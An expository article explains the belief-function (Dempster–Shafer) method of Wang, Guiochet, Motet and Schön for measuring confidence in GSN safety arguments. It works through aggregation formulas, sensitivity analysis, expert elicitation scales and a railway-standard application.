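# Wang, Guiochet, Motet and Schön's belief-function method for measuring confidence in safety arguments

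## What the method measures and where it came from

The belief-function method of Rui Wang, Jérémie Guiochet, Gilles Motet and Walter Schön measures how much confidence one should have in a safety argument. The four researchers published it between 2016 and 2019, and the work was centred at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. An assessor starts from a diagram of the argument, assigns degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each claim at the bottom, and uses formulas to combine these upwards until the top claim also has all three numbers. The arithmetic comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory and represents uncertainty separately from disbelief.

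The method measures trust in the argument, which is easy to confuse with the reliability of the system. A belief of 0.9 in "the signalling system is safe" means that the assessor, after considering the evidence and the reasoning, assigns nine tenths of the available weight to that claim. It does not mean that an accident is expected on one journey in ten.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

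A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators in aviation, rail and other industries often want one before they certify a system. Most of the writing goes into justifying, hazard by hazard, how the designers have reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Readers include developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities, according to the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the Safety-Critical Systems Club's reference for drawing such arguments.

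Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s and draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on the structure of arguments. In its diagrams, a rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the goals beneath it support the one above. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context for a claim and any assumptions left unproven.

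*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives a small example adapted from an older GSN pattern. The top goal is "System X is safe". The strategy below it is to argue over every hazard on a list, which is attached as context. Each hazard has its own sub-goal, such as "the design deals with hazard 1". Each sub-goal is supported by a solution, perhaps a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of component failures that could cause the hazard. The sub-goals are premises and the top goal is their conclusion. By joining them with arrows, the argument's author asserts that the premises, if all true, are enough to establish the conclusion.

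The SCSC standard warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and it leaves readers to decide how far they believe the top claim. A diagram based on years of test data can look identical to one based on very little evidence. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) still describe GSN as lacking any built-in way to derive confidence from the diagram.

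A reviewer of the example above would want to know whether the team found all the hazards and whether the treatment of each one works. Two such questions are manageable, but real arguments are much larger, and a reviewer who must keep dozens of doubts in mind has no obvious way to tell which ones matter for the top claim. Wang, Guiochet, Motet and Schön complained in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019) that assessors usually do this work by hand and depend heavily on subjective expertise.

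A group that included GSN's originators had proposed a non-numerical remedy, a second GSN argument written solely to defend the evidence and inferences of the first. Guiochet and colleagues objected that such confidence arguments can become complex. They preferred to quantify, while conceding that the choice was controversial, because an assessor can then vary one input at a time and see how much confidence in the top claim changes. This is a fairly modest reason for quantifying, since it requires a ranking of weak points more than a trustworthy final score.

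### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Dempster–Shafer theory starts from a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is right. For a claim such as "the design deals with hazard 1", the possible answers are true and false. Ordinary probability theory divides a total weight of 1 between these two answers. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows weight on *sets* of answers, so the weight can be divided among {true}, {false} and {true, false}. The weight on a set is called its mass. The formal definition, given in the reference article *The Dempster-Shafer Theory*, requires all the masses to sum to 1 and the empty set to have no mass.

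Guiochet and colleagues illustrate this with an indicator light that is either on or off. Suppose an observer assigns a mass of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". For the claim "the light is on", belief is then 0.2, disbelief is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.3. The uncertainty is the mass that the observer has no reason to assign to either state. Assigning all the mass to "on or off" would represent total ignorance.

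A fourth quantity, plausibility, follows from the other three. It is the total mass that does not contradict the claim:

$$Pl(A) = 1 - Bel(\text{not } A)$$

The plausibility of "the light is on" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is also the belief of 0.2 plus the uncommitted 0.3. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper ends of a range, here 0.2 to 0.5, and the width of the range is the uncertainty.

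A single probability cannot show this width. Two assessors might both put the probability of a claim at 0.5, one after studying a lot of evidence that points equally both ways and the other after studying none. Subjective Logic, a later calculus that also works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, has a counting formula that shows the difference. As Herd and colleagues present it, with *r* items of evidence for a claim, *s* against and the customary constant of 2, belief is *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief is *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r*+*s*+2). Nine items on each side give 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, while no evidence gives 0, 0 and 1, although the expected probability is 0.5 in both cases.

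A defender of probability can fairly reply that an assessor could hold a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single figure. The distribution would be flat for an assessor who has seen no evidence and peaked for one who has seen a lot. Herd and colleagues use this kind of correspondence between their triples and a standard family of distributions. So the example counts against summarising an assessor's state of mind in one number, and much less against probability theory as a whole. The practical attraction of the triple for safety reviewers is that they can read it directly. High disbelief means there is evidence against the claim, while high uncertainty means someone should collect more evidence.

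Glenn Shafer, the statistician who gave the theory its general form, explains the same distinction with an example of testimony in *Probability judgement* (Shafer, 2016). A friend called Betty reports that a tree limb has fallen on Shafer's car, and he puts the probability that she is reliable at 0.9. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but it may have fallen even if she is not. Her report therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that the limb fell and a belief of zero, rather than 0.1, that it didn't. This *belief* of zero means only that Betty has given no reason to think the limb didn't fall, whereas a *probability* of zero would mean it certainly fell.

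### Combining two sources with Dempster's rule

Arguments rarely rest on one item of evidence, so the theory needs a way of pooling masses from several. Dempster's rule is the standard one. Given masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ from two independent sources, one multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Products for pairs with nothing in common represent contradictions. The rule discards them and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again:

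$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

where *A* is any non-empty set and *K* is the total weight of the contradictions.

Shafer adds a second witness, Sally, who is also reliable with probability 0.9 and who independently says that the limb fell. The matter stays open only if neither witness is reliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Belief that the limb fell therefore rises to 0.99.

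Now let Sally say that no limb fell. The four products are:

| | Sally reliable: no limb fell (0.9) | Sally unreliable: either answer (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Betty reliable: a limb fell (0.9)** | 0.81, contradiction | 0.09, a limb fell |
| **Betty unreliable: either answer (0.1)** | 0.09, no limb fell | 0.01, either answer |

The contradiction has 0.81 of the weight, which leaves 0.19. Dividing the other three cells by 0.19 gives a belief of 9/19 (about 0.47) that the limb fell, a disbelief of 9/19, and an uncertainty of 1/19 (about 0.05). Each witness alone had left 0.1 uncommitted, so the uncertainty fell even though the two contradicted each other. This makes sense because both women were assumed to be so reliable that one of them is very probably right. But someone who looks only at the uncertainty will miss the disagreement, which shows up as equal belief and disbelief. Critics have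 also objected to the rescaling step in cases of heavy conflict.

Multiplying as above assumes that the witnesses' errors are independent. Suppose, in another of Shafer's examples, that both witnesses report hearing a burglar, but both might have mistaken a dog for one. Their errors now have a common cause, so multiplying would overstate the strength of their combined testimony. Shafer's solution is to treat whether there was a dog as a separate question with its own evidence. The remaining uncertainties in the two testimonies are then independent again. The same problem arises with safety evidence. Herd and colleagues observe that assessors often break the independence assumption in practice, for instance when several metrics rely on one dataset.

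Belief-function theory is several decades older than its use in safety engineering. Arthur Dempster developed its foundations in the 1960s, and Shafer made it a general theory of belief functions in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. People now usually call it Dempster-Shafer theory, although Shafer has written that Dempster's work came ten years earlier and already contained all the basic ideas. The theory's way of combining testimony goes back further, to George Hooper in 1699 and Jakob Bernoulli in 1713.

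### From a walking robot to a general method

The Toulouse work on confidence grew out of robotics. *Analyse et justification de la sécurité de systèmes robotiques en interaction physique* (Do Hoang, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Quynh Anh Do Hoang defended on 17 March 2015, is about robots that share space with people and touch them. Its test case was MIRAS, a robot that helps patients stand up, walk and sit down again. The risks of the robot's final version could not be estimated even qualitatively, so Do Hoang built a safety case in GSN instead, which raised the question of how far to trust it. To answer that question, Do Hoang turned the GSN diagram into a confidence network and computed with it as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node's probability depends on the nodes that feed it. Guiochet was one of the supervisors, Schön, then at the Université de Technologie de Compiègne,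 was one of the two reviewers, and Motet chaired the jury, so three of the four researchers behind the later method already knew this work closely.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Mohamed Kaâniche published the model separately in 2015. They took their definition of confidence from Dempster–Shafer theory but fixed disbelief at zero, leaving only confidence and uncertainty. This let them use existing Bayesian-network software, and they reported that computing the 65-node MIRAS graph and ranking its most influential elements took a few minutes. But an assessor who thought a claim was false could not record that. The researchers named three challenges: defining confidence formally, estimating it, and propagating it from the bottom of an argument to the top. They addressed the first and third, and said that everything depended on input values they had not yet determined.

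Wang's doctoral work came next. According to the laboratory's own account, LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, it addressed how to define trust in an argument formally and how to aggregate and propagate that trust. Wang and the others used all three quantities in the definition, bringing back disbelief. For propagation, they derived new rules from belief functions, including rules for complementary premises and for redundant ones. In 2017, during this work, they also added estimation, which had been missing.

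The publications came out as follows. Schön is an author of three of the five papers; Wang, Guiochet and Motet signed all five.

- *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment*, which all four authors presented at the BELIEF conference in 2016, added annotations to GSN diagrams to mark where the doubts lie. It also sorted inferences into three types by their effect on confidence.
- Wang, Guiochet and Motet (2016), in *A Framework for Assessing Safety Argumentation Confidence*, took the method to a workshop on resilient software in Gothenburg. They asked whether the constraints that standards impose on software development really deliver dependable software, and tried their approach on an extract of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.
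- Wang, Guiochet and Motet (2017), in *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, turned to the source of the numbers. At the SAFECOMP conference they showed how to convert an expert's decision about a claim, together with the expert's confidence in that decision, into Dempster–Shafer values, and reported a survey of safety experts as a preliminary validation.
- *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case*, by all four, appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in 2018. The authors drew the reasoning implicit in the European EN 5012x railway standards as a GSN argument, then used a survey of experts to estimate its confidence parameters.
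- Wang's thesis, *Confidence in safety argument*, also dates from 2018 and presents the approach as an assessment framework built on belief functions.
- The four authors' 2019 article in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, is the most mathematical of the set. It derives the aggregation rules with the help of Dempster's rule for arguments with one premise, with two and with any number, and examines how sensitive the results are to each input.

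## Locating the doubts and combining them

Suppose the claim "the system is fit for use" rests on one premise, "tests are conclusive". A reviewer might doubt the premise because the tests may have gone wrong, for instance if someone ran them on an old version of the software. The reviewer might also doubt that the premise supports the claim, since even tests that went perfectly may cover too little. Guiochet and colleagues built their 2015 model on this distinction. In the model, trustworthiness is how far one can believe the premise itself, and appropriateness is how well the premise, if true, supports the conclusion.

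The two doubts need different remedies. Repeating the same tests under supervision makes the results more trustworthy but no more relevant to the claim.

### Marking the doubts on the diagram

The pair comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), which proposes defending a safety argument with a second, non-numerical argument. The paper places small black rectangles, called assurance claim points, on the links of a GSN diagram. Each rectangle marks an assertion that a sceptic could challenge. On a link between a claim and its sub-claims, the assertion is that the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim. On a link to context, such as a hazard list, it is that the list suits this system and is free of flaws. On a link to evidence, it is that the evidence is appropriate and trustworthy. For a stress test, a reviewer would ask whether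 this type of test can support the claim and whether the testers followed the procedure.

Hawkins and colleagues also list ways in which software testing can mislead. Most concern trustworthiness: a faulty oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct), testers who depart from the procedure, mixed-up versions, and results corrupted before analysis. Imperfect coverage fits better under appropriateness, since every reported result may still be accurate. Test cases that fail to capture the safety requirements could go under either heading. An assessor has to pick one, because counting the same weakness under both would lower the final confidence twice.

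Hawkins and colleagues left quantification to people who believed it would be useful. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) quantified confidence in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, but only for the evidence at the bottom of an argument. Their example is a hazard log cited to show that a team has identified and recorded all hazards. They assess the log's trustworthiness by the process, people and tools that produced it, and its appropriateness by its intent and its role in the argument. They drew these factors from interviews with safety experts, then checked them against 16 assessment checklists from aerospace, avionics, rail and defence. An assessor grades each factor on a scale from poor to excellent, and may spread belief over several grades or leave some of it unassigned.

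Nair and colleagues treat trustworthiness and appropriateness as two components of an overall grade, each with a weight of one half in their example. If a well-kept hazard log for the wrong system were rated "excellent" for trustworthiness and "poor" for appropriateness, its overall grade would still include some belief in "excellent". Guiochet and colleagues multiply the two properties instead, so irrelevant evidence contributes nothing, however trustworthy it is. Multiplication seems the better choice for a safety argument.

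### The 2015 formulas

Guiochet and colleagues write *g*(B) for confidence in premise B, a number from 0 to 1, and *p* for confidence in the step from B to the conclusion A. With a single premise:

$$g(A) = p \cdot g(B)$$

If *g*(B) is 0.8 and *p* is 0.9, confidence in "the system is fit for use" is 0.72. The other 0.28 is uncertainty, because this model fixes disbelief at zero. An assessor estimates *g* directly only for the elements at the bottom of the diagram. For elements further up, the assessor judges only the links and calculates *g* with the formula.

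Now add a second premise C, "formal verification has been performed", meaning that someone has checked the design by mathematical proof. Tests and proof each support the claim separately, so some confidence would survive if one of them turned out to be worthless. The 2015 paper calls such an argument alternative, and LAAS-CNRS now calls the premises redundant. With *q* as the confidence in the step from C to A, the formula is:

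$$g(A) = p\,g(B) + q\,g(C) - p\,q\,g(B)\,g(C)$$

It comes from the noisy-or, a standard model in Bayesian networks in which each cause can produce the effect but may fail to. The usual "leaky" version allows a small chance of the effect even when every cause is absent. Guiochet and colleagues removed this leak because an argument whose premises nobody believes should give no confidence.

In their worked case, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.7, *g*(B) = 0.8 and *g*(C) = 0.7. The tests contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the proof contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Adding these and subtracting their product, 0.3528, gives 0.8572. The remaining 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.1428 is the weight of both lines of evidence failing, the only case in which the claim lacks support.

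Other arguments need all their premises together. "System X is safe" requires the designers to have dealt with hazard 1 and with hazard 2, and success with one cannot make up for failure with the other. For these complementary arguments Guiochet and colleagues considered the models already in use, ran several simulations and then designed a formula of their own. They specify the confidence in A at four corner points:

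| Confidence in B | Confidence in C | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *v* |
| 1 | 0 | *v*(1 − *q*) |
| 0 | 1 | *v*(1 − *p*) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here *p* and *q* are the weights of B and C, meaning how much confidence is lost when that premise fails, and *v* is their average, (*p* + *q*)/2. For values between the corners, one weights each row by how far B and C are believed or not:

$$g(A) = v\,[\,g(B)g(C) + (1-q)\,g(B)(1-g(C)) + (1-p)(1-g(B))\,g(C)\,]$$

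The inputs from the worked case give *v* = 0.8 and *g*(A) = 0.5168, far below the 0.8572 of the redundant formula.

The weights are meant to make doubt about a minor hazard lower confidence less than doubt about a severe one, but they also set the ceiling *v*. Suppose a severe hazard has weight 1, a minor one has weight 0.1, and the assessor is fully confident that the designers have dealt with both. The ceiling is then 0.55, and so is the confidence that the system is safe. With the severe hazard alone, the single-premise formula with *p* = 1 would have given 1. Adding a minor hazard that everyone agrees is under control has nearly halved the result, because one parameter expresses both the importance of a premise and the strength of the inference.

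Real diagrams mix redundant and complementary arguments. Guiochet and colleagues handle this by combining the redundant premises into an intermediate node, which then serves as one premise of a complementary argument. They treat context in the same way, as something the conclusion needs in addition to its premises. If the tests and the proof above both depend on a description of the operating environment that the assessor believes to degree 0.9, and both weights are 1, confidence falls from 0.8572 to about 0.77.

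The 2015 paper reports one full-sized case, the trial on the rehabilitation robot. The complementary formula applied to all but two of the arguments in its 65-node graph, and those two were redundant.

### Bringing disbelief back

The 2015 model fixes disbelief at zero, so it gives the same result whether nobody has attempted a proof or the proof failed because the verifier found a fault, although a reviewer would regard these as very different situations. In both cases the assessor can only set *g*(C) to 0, which leaves the 0.72 from the tests.

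Dempster's rule can separate them. When both sources support the claim, it gives the same answer as the redundant formula. The tests put 0.72 on "fit for use" and leave 0.28 uncommitted, the proof puts 0.49 there and leaves 0.51, and the combined belief is again 0.8572. Now suppose that the verifier finds a fault, so that the 0.49 goes to "not fit for use". The four products are:

| | Verification: not fit (0.49) | Verification: uncommitted (0.51) |
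|---|---|---|
| **Tests: fit (0.72)** | 0.3528, contradiction | 0.3672, fit |
| **Tests: uncommitted (0.28)** | 0.1372, not fit | 0.1428, either |

Removing the contradiction and dividing the rest by 0.6472 gives a belief of 0.57, a disbelief of 0.21 and an uncertainty of 0.22. The fault has lowered belief from 0.72 to 0.57 and also shows up as disbelief.

This calculation applies Dempster's general rule to the 2015 example, rather than one of the aggregation rules that Wang, Guiochet, Motet and Schön later published. Those rules use the same mathematics. *A Framework for Assessing Safety Argumentation Confidence* presents its approach as fully consistent with Dempster–Shafer theory and as having a complete set of parameters with intuitive interpretations. Such a set was difficult to provide with the complementary formula, because *p* and *q* each had two roles in it.

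The type of argument also determines how disbelief in a premise affects the conclusion. Suppose a system is safe exactly when its designers have dealt with two hazards. The assessor's belief, disbelief and uncertainty are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first hazard and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. If the two assessments are independent, belief in the conclusion is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Disbelief is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, higher than for either hazard alone, because one untreated hazard is enough to make the system unsafe. The remaining 0.16 is uncertainty. In a redundant argument, a false premise need not count against the conclusion at all. For example, inconclusive tests don't show that a system is unfit.

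*D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* reasonably classified inferences by their effect on confidence rather than their appearance in a diagram. The rules in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* cover any number of premises, although Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, describe the method as accepting at most two. A later method by Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, starts from logical expressions that link premises to the conclusion.

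### Choosing between complementary and redundant

Guiochet and colleagues took the distinction between alternative and complementary arguments from Cyra and Górski's *Support for argument structures review and assessment* (2011), which presents an earlier method based on Dempster–Shafer theory. To apply the distinction, an assessor can imagine that one premise is worthless and ask how much of the case for the conclusion is left. The premises are alternative, or redundant, if the other one still supports the whole conclusion, and complementary if part of the conclusion loses its support.

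The arrows in a GSN diagram look the same whether the sub-claims are complementary or redundant. One of the example diagrams in Hawkins and colleagues contains both types. At the top, a strategy labelled "argument over all hazards" joins the safety claim to a sub-claim for each hazard, and these are complementary. Lower down, "argument over diverse evidence" joins one of those sub-claims to two evidence claims, which look redundant. Only the wording of the strategies distinguishes the two types. The 2015 model treats strategies as purely descriptive and leaves them out of the confidence network, so an assessor has to read the type from them before discarding them.

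Some pairs of premises fit neither type neatly. If the formal proof covers the control algorithm while the tests exercise the whole machine, the two are redundant for faults in the algorithm, but only the tests can reveal faults in the motors. Splitting the claim into one about the algorithm and one about the hardware would let the assessor classify each part correctly. Redundancy also requires independent sources of error. If the proof and the tests both rely on the same mistaken requirements document, the formula for redundant premises will overstate confidence in the claim.

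Choosing the wrong formula can change the result more than any plausible error in the inputs. Suppose an assessor is 0.9 confident that the designers have dealt with hazard 1 and has no confidence that they have dealt with hazard 2, with every weight set to 1. The complementary formula correctly gives 0, but the redundant formula gives 0.9, which ignores hazard 2. The opposite mistake can make additional evidence reduce confidence. With weights of 1, tests believed to degree 0.8 alone justify confidence of 0.8, but adding a proof believed to degree 0.7 and treating the two as complementary lowers the result to 0.56. This second mistake mostly costs money, while the first could put an unsafe system into service.

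Even a correctly classified complementary argument needs high confidence in every premise. When all the weights are 1, the 2015 complementary formula for two premises is the product of the confidences. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used such a product in a separate, purely probabilistic method, which they applied to part of an argument that an AI system could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven necessary components, and each needed a confidence of 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. They suggest that supporting a single claim with several diverse sub-arguments might ease the problem. Under the redundant formula, two independent and fully appropriate lines of argument would reach 95% with only about 78% confidence in each. But this helps only where a second line of argument exists, and the robot case had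 just two such places.

### Varying one input at a time

Once the graph is complete, an assessor can find which input most affects confidence in the top claim. Guiochet and colleagues set each input in turn to 0 and then to 1, holding the others at their estimated values, and record the range of confidence that results. They plot these ranges as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, called a tornado graph. In the worked case, varying *g*(B) moves confidence between 0.49 and 0.949, the widest range of any input. The table applies the same analysis to the complementary formula, using the same starting values.

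| Change to the inputs | Redundant | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.517 |
| *g*(B) = 0 | 0.490 | 0.056 |
| *g*(B) = 1 | 0.949 | 0.632 |
| *g*(C) = 0 | 0.720 | 0.192 |
| *g*(C) = 1 | 0.916 | 0.656 |
| *g*(B) = *g*(C) = 1 | 0.970 | 0.800 |

Better tests (B) raise confidence more than a better proof (C) in the redundant column, but slightly less in the complementary column. The choice of type therefore affects which evidence is better to improve, as well as the score.

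Guiochet and colleagues acknowledge that the technique doesn't show the effect of changing several inputs together or which inputs would be easiest to improve. The last row of the table illustrates the first limit. In the complementary case, perfecting both premises adds 0.283, more than the 0.254 sum of the two separate gains. In the redundant case it adds 0.113, less than the sum of 0.151. A team that plans its work from a tornado graph will therefore tend to undervalue joint improvements when premises are complementary and overvalue them when premises are redundant.

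The 2019 article uses sensitivity analysis differently, as a preliminary validation of the aggregation rules. It can expose a badly designed rule, such as one that raises confidence in the conclusion when a premise gets weaker, or one in which a supposedly vital premise makes no difference. It can also show an assessor what each parameter does. For the 2015 formulas, Guiochet and colleagues cite a similar check of the limiting cases in Do Hoang's thesis, which found that the complementary formula behaved as intended.

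But many rules would pass a check of the trends. Other researchers had already used a plain product and a weighted average for complementary arguments. On the worked inputs, the product gives 0.56, an average weighted by *p* and *q* gives 0.76, and the 2015 formula gives 0.52. All three rise when either premise improves, so the check can't determine which figure is right. It is even weaker for the 2015 formula, because its designers chose that formula after simulations to obtain those trends. Choosing between 0.52 and 0.76 would require comparing the rules with outside evidence, such as the judgement of experienced assessors or the later safety record of systems whose arguments had been scored.

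## Getting the numbers from experts, and the railway application

The formulas need values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty for every claim at the bottom of the diagram. Few engineers could directly state these values as, for example, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, Wang, Guiochet and Motet therefore ask experts for two simpler judgements, a decision on each of these claims and their confidence in that decision. They then convert each pair of judgements into Dempster–Shafer values.

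### From an answer to three numbers

Cyra and Górski, whose work Wang, Guiochet and Motet cite, had already built a method on the same pair of judgements. An earlier method by Górski and a colleague had used numerical scales that nobody had defined, so Cyra and Górski replaced them with words. Their decision scale has four levels and their confidence scale has six. By default the words take evenly spaced values:

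| Decision | Value | Confidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectable | 0 | Lack of confidence | 0 |
| Opposable | 1/3 | Very low | 0.2 |
| Tolerable | 2/3 | Low | 0.4 |
| Acceptable | 1 | High | 0.6 |
| | | Very high | 0.8 |
| | | For sure | 1 |

The conversion divides the confidence between belief and disbelief according to the decision, and whatever confidence is missing becomes uncertainty:

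$$Bel = Conf \times Dec, \qquad Disb = Conf \times (1 - Dec), \qquad Unc = 1 - Conf$$

An expert who has no evidence either way answers "lack of confidence" and stops there. Otherwise, the expert reaches a decision by comparing the evidence for and against the claim, then rates their confidence in that decision by estimating how much more evidence they would need to be sure of it.

One of Cyra and Górski's examples is a claim that the devices feeding data into a personal health service conform to the European Medical Devices Directive. If the evidence shows that the devices meet most requirements but fail a significant one, the expert chooses "opposable", so *Dec* is 1/3. If the evidence is also substantial but incomplete, the expert chooses "high confidence", so *Conf* is 0.6. Belief is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, disbelief is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The table adds two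 more of their examples and the case of no evidence.

| What the expert knows | Answer | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The devices fail one significant requirement | Opposable, high confidence | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The evidence shows conformity, but formal certification is still to come | Acceptable, very high confidence | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A formal review listed the data channels, and the argument omits some minor ones | Tolerable, for sure | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
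| Nothing | Lack of confidence | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is debatable. The argument doesn't cover the minor channels, but nobody has found anything wrong with them. Another expert could reasonably call the reasoning acceptable with high confidence, which would give a belief of 0.60, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.40. The two answers give similar beliefs, but the first indicates a flaw in the argument and the second a need for more evidence. So experts need to agree in advance whether incomplete coverage lowers the decision or the confidence.

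The conversion also works in reverse, so an assessor can report the final result in words. Confidence is belief plus disbelief, and the decision value is belief divided by confidence. The two-hazard argument in the previous section ended with a belief of 0.56 and a disbelief of 0.28. This gives a confidence of 0.84 and a decision value of 0.67, and the nearest words are "tolerable, with very high confidence".

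### Judging the links

An expert rates evidence by examining it. To rate a link, the expert supposes that the tests are conclusive and judges how far that would establish that the system is fit for use. The expert has to set aside any doubts about the actual tests to avoid counting them twice.

In Cyra and Górski's method, the assessor rates the warrant, a statement of why the premises support the conclusion, on the same two scales as the evidence. Their rules use only the belief in the warrant, so the result can be the same whether the assessor thinks the reasoning is partly wrong or merely lacks grounds to trust it. The argument's developer, whose work is under review, chooses the type of inference and sets the weights of complementary premises. These choices can change the result a great deal, so an independent assessor should check them.

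Weights are hard to judge directly, but an assessor can try to infer them from hypothetical cases. Suppose an expert thinks that tests and a proof would together justify a confidence of 0.8, and that either one alone would justify 0.4. This opinion is coherent, but the complementary formula of 2015 can't represent it. When both premises are fully believed, the formula gives the average of the two weights, which must therefore be 0.8. When only one premise is believed, the formula multiplies that average by 1 minus the weight of the other premise. Since 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, each weight would have to be 0.5, but then their average would be 0.5 instead of 0.8.

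The later method by Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet has more parameters. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists what an assessor must provide at each step of an argument. The assessor chooses how the premises combine, then judges each premise's effect on the conclusion if it is true and, separately, if it is false. The assessor also makes two judgements for the cases where all the premises are true and where all are false. With two premises, this makes seven judgements about the step, plus a decision and a confidence for each item of evidence.

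The questions about false premises are useful because they let disbelief in a premise count against the conclusion only where the expert thinks it should.

### How steady the answers are

Cyra and Górski acknowledged that they had no evidence for spacing the words evenly, and ran an experiment to find better values. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on arguments of this kind. Each student worked with one of three combination rules and five simple arguments. For each argument, the students received ten sets of premise ratings and rated the conclusion that followed from each set. Each student gave 50 ratings and later repeated ten of them. The researchers excluded incomplete or plainly unreasonable questionnaires, along with one from a student who had cheated, and analysed the remaining 24.

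They then adjusted the numerical values of the words separately for each rule, so that the rule matched the students' conclusions as closely as possible. As a result, "high confidence" can stand for different numbers in redundant and complementary arguments. The table shows typical differences (root mean squares), measured in steps between neighbouring words on the scale.

| Type of argument | Same student, repeated: confidence | Same student, repeated: decision | Student against rule: confidence | Student against rule: decision |
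|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary, weighted average | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Every premise necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The rules' results differed from the students' answers by about as much as the students' own answers varied, and Cyra and Górski concluded that these data could not support a better match. But they measured the match on the same answers they had used to adjust the values, with only six to ten students per rule, so a new group might agree with the rules less well.

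The repeated answers matter more for anyone using such a method. Students who saw the same premises twice typically moved by about one step on the confidence scale, or 0.2 if the steps are evenly spaced. Suppose a conclusion needs two claims, and an expert rates both "acceptable, with very high confidence", a belief of 0.8 each. Multiplying the beliefs gives 0.64. If both answers were one step lower, the result would be 0.36, and if both were one step higher, it would be 1. Experienced assessors rating evidence may be more consistent than students rating conclusions, but they would have to be much more consistent for the second decimal place to be meaningful.

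Wang, Guiochet and Motet surveyed safety experts, who are closer than students to the people who would use the method, and described the result as a preliminary validation. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* also relies on a survey of safety experts, but uses it to estimate the confidence parameters. The two papers almost certainly draw on one survey, since both cite a 2017 "Questionnaire for safety argument assessment research", which the *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* dates to January.

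The second paper is therefore not independent confirmation of the first. Researchers can also use a survey either to estimate parameters, taking the experts' answers as input, or to validate a rule, comparing its output with the experts' own conclusions. If they use the same answers for both, some of the agreement is built in, as it was in the student experiment. A fairer test would have a separate group of experts rate arguments that were not used in the estimation.

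Averaging the answers can also hide disagreement among respondents. If half rate a link at 1 and half at 0.2, the average is 0.6, the same as if everyone had answered 0.6. An assessor who sees only the average can't tell sharp disagreement from shared, moderate doubt.

### The railway standards and wheel slide protection

EN 50129 is the European standard that sets the conditions for accepting safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling. It requires developers to show in a safety case that their system meets these conditions. It also gives high-level safety objectives and recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), which is higher for safety functions that must be more dependable. EN 50129 has two companion standards, EN 50126, which covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety in general, and EN 50128, which covers software.

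The standard doesn't explain why the techniques it recommends achieve the objectives. In *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case*, Wang, Guiochet, Motet and Schön trace the recommendations to experts' belief that the techniques are effective and efficient. They ask how to formalise and assess that belief, and how much confidence it justifies in a railway system's safety.

Wang et al. first drew the safety case as a GSN argument that follows the EN 5012x standards. A developer can show that a team used a recommended technique, and the standard gives the objective, but a reviewer also needs a reason to think that the technique achieves the objective. The diagram makes this missing inference explicit, so a reviewer can question it and an expert can rate it.

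The second step was to apply the Dempster–Shafer framework to the diagram and estimate its confidence parameters from the survey. A survey suits this task because experts can largely judge appropriateness, meaning how far a properly applied technique supports an objective, without seeing the particular product. They can't judge whether a particular supplier's engineers applied the technique properly, so an assessor has to rate trustworthiness again for every project.

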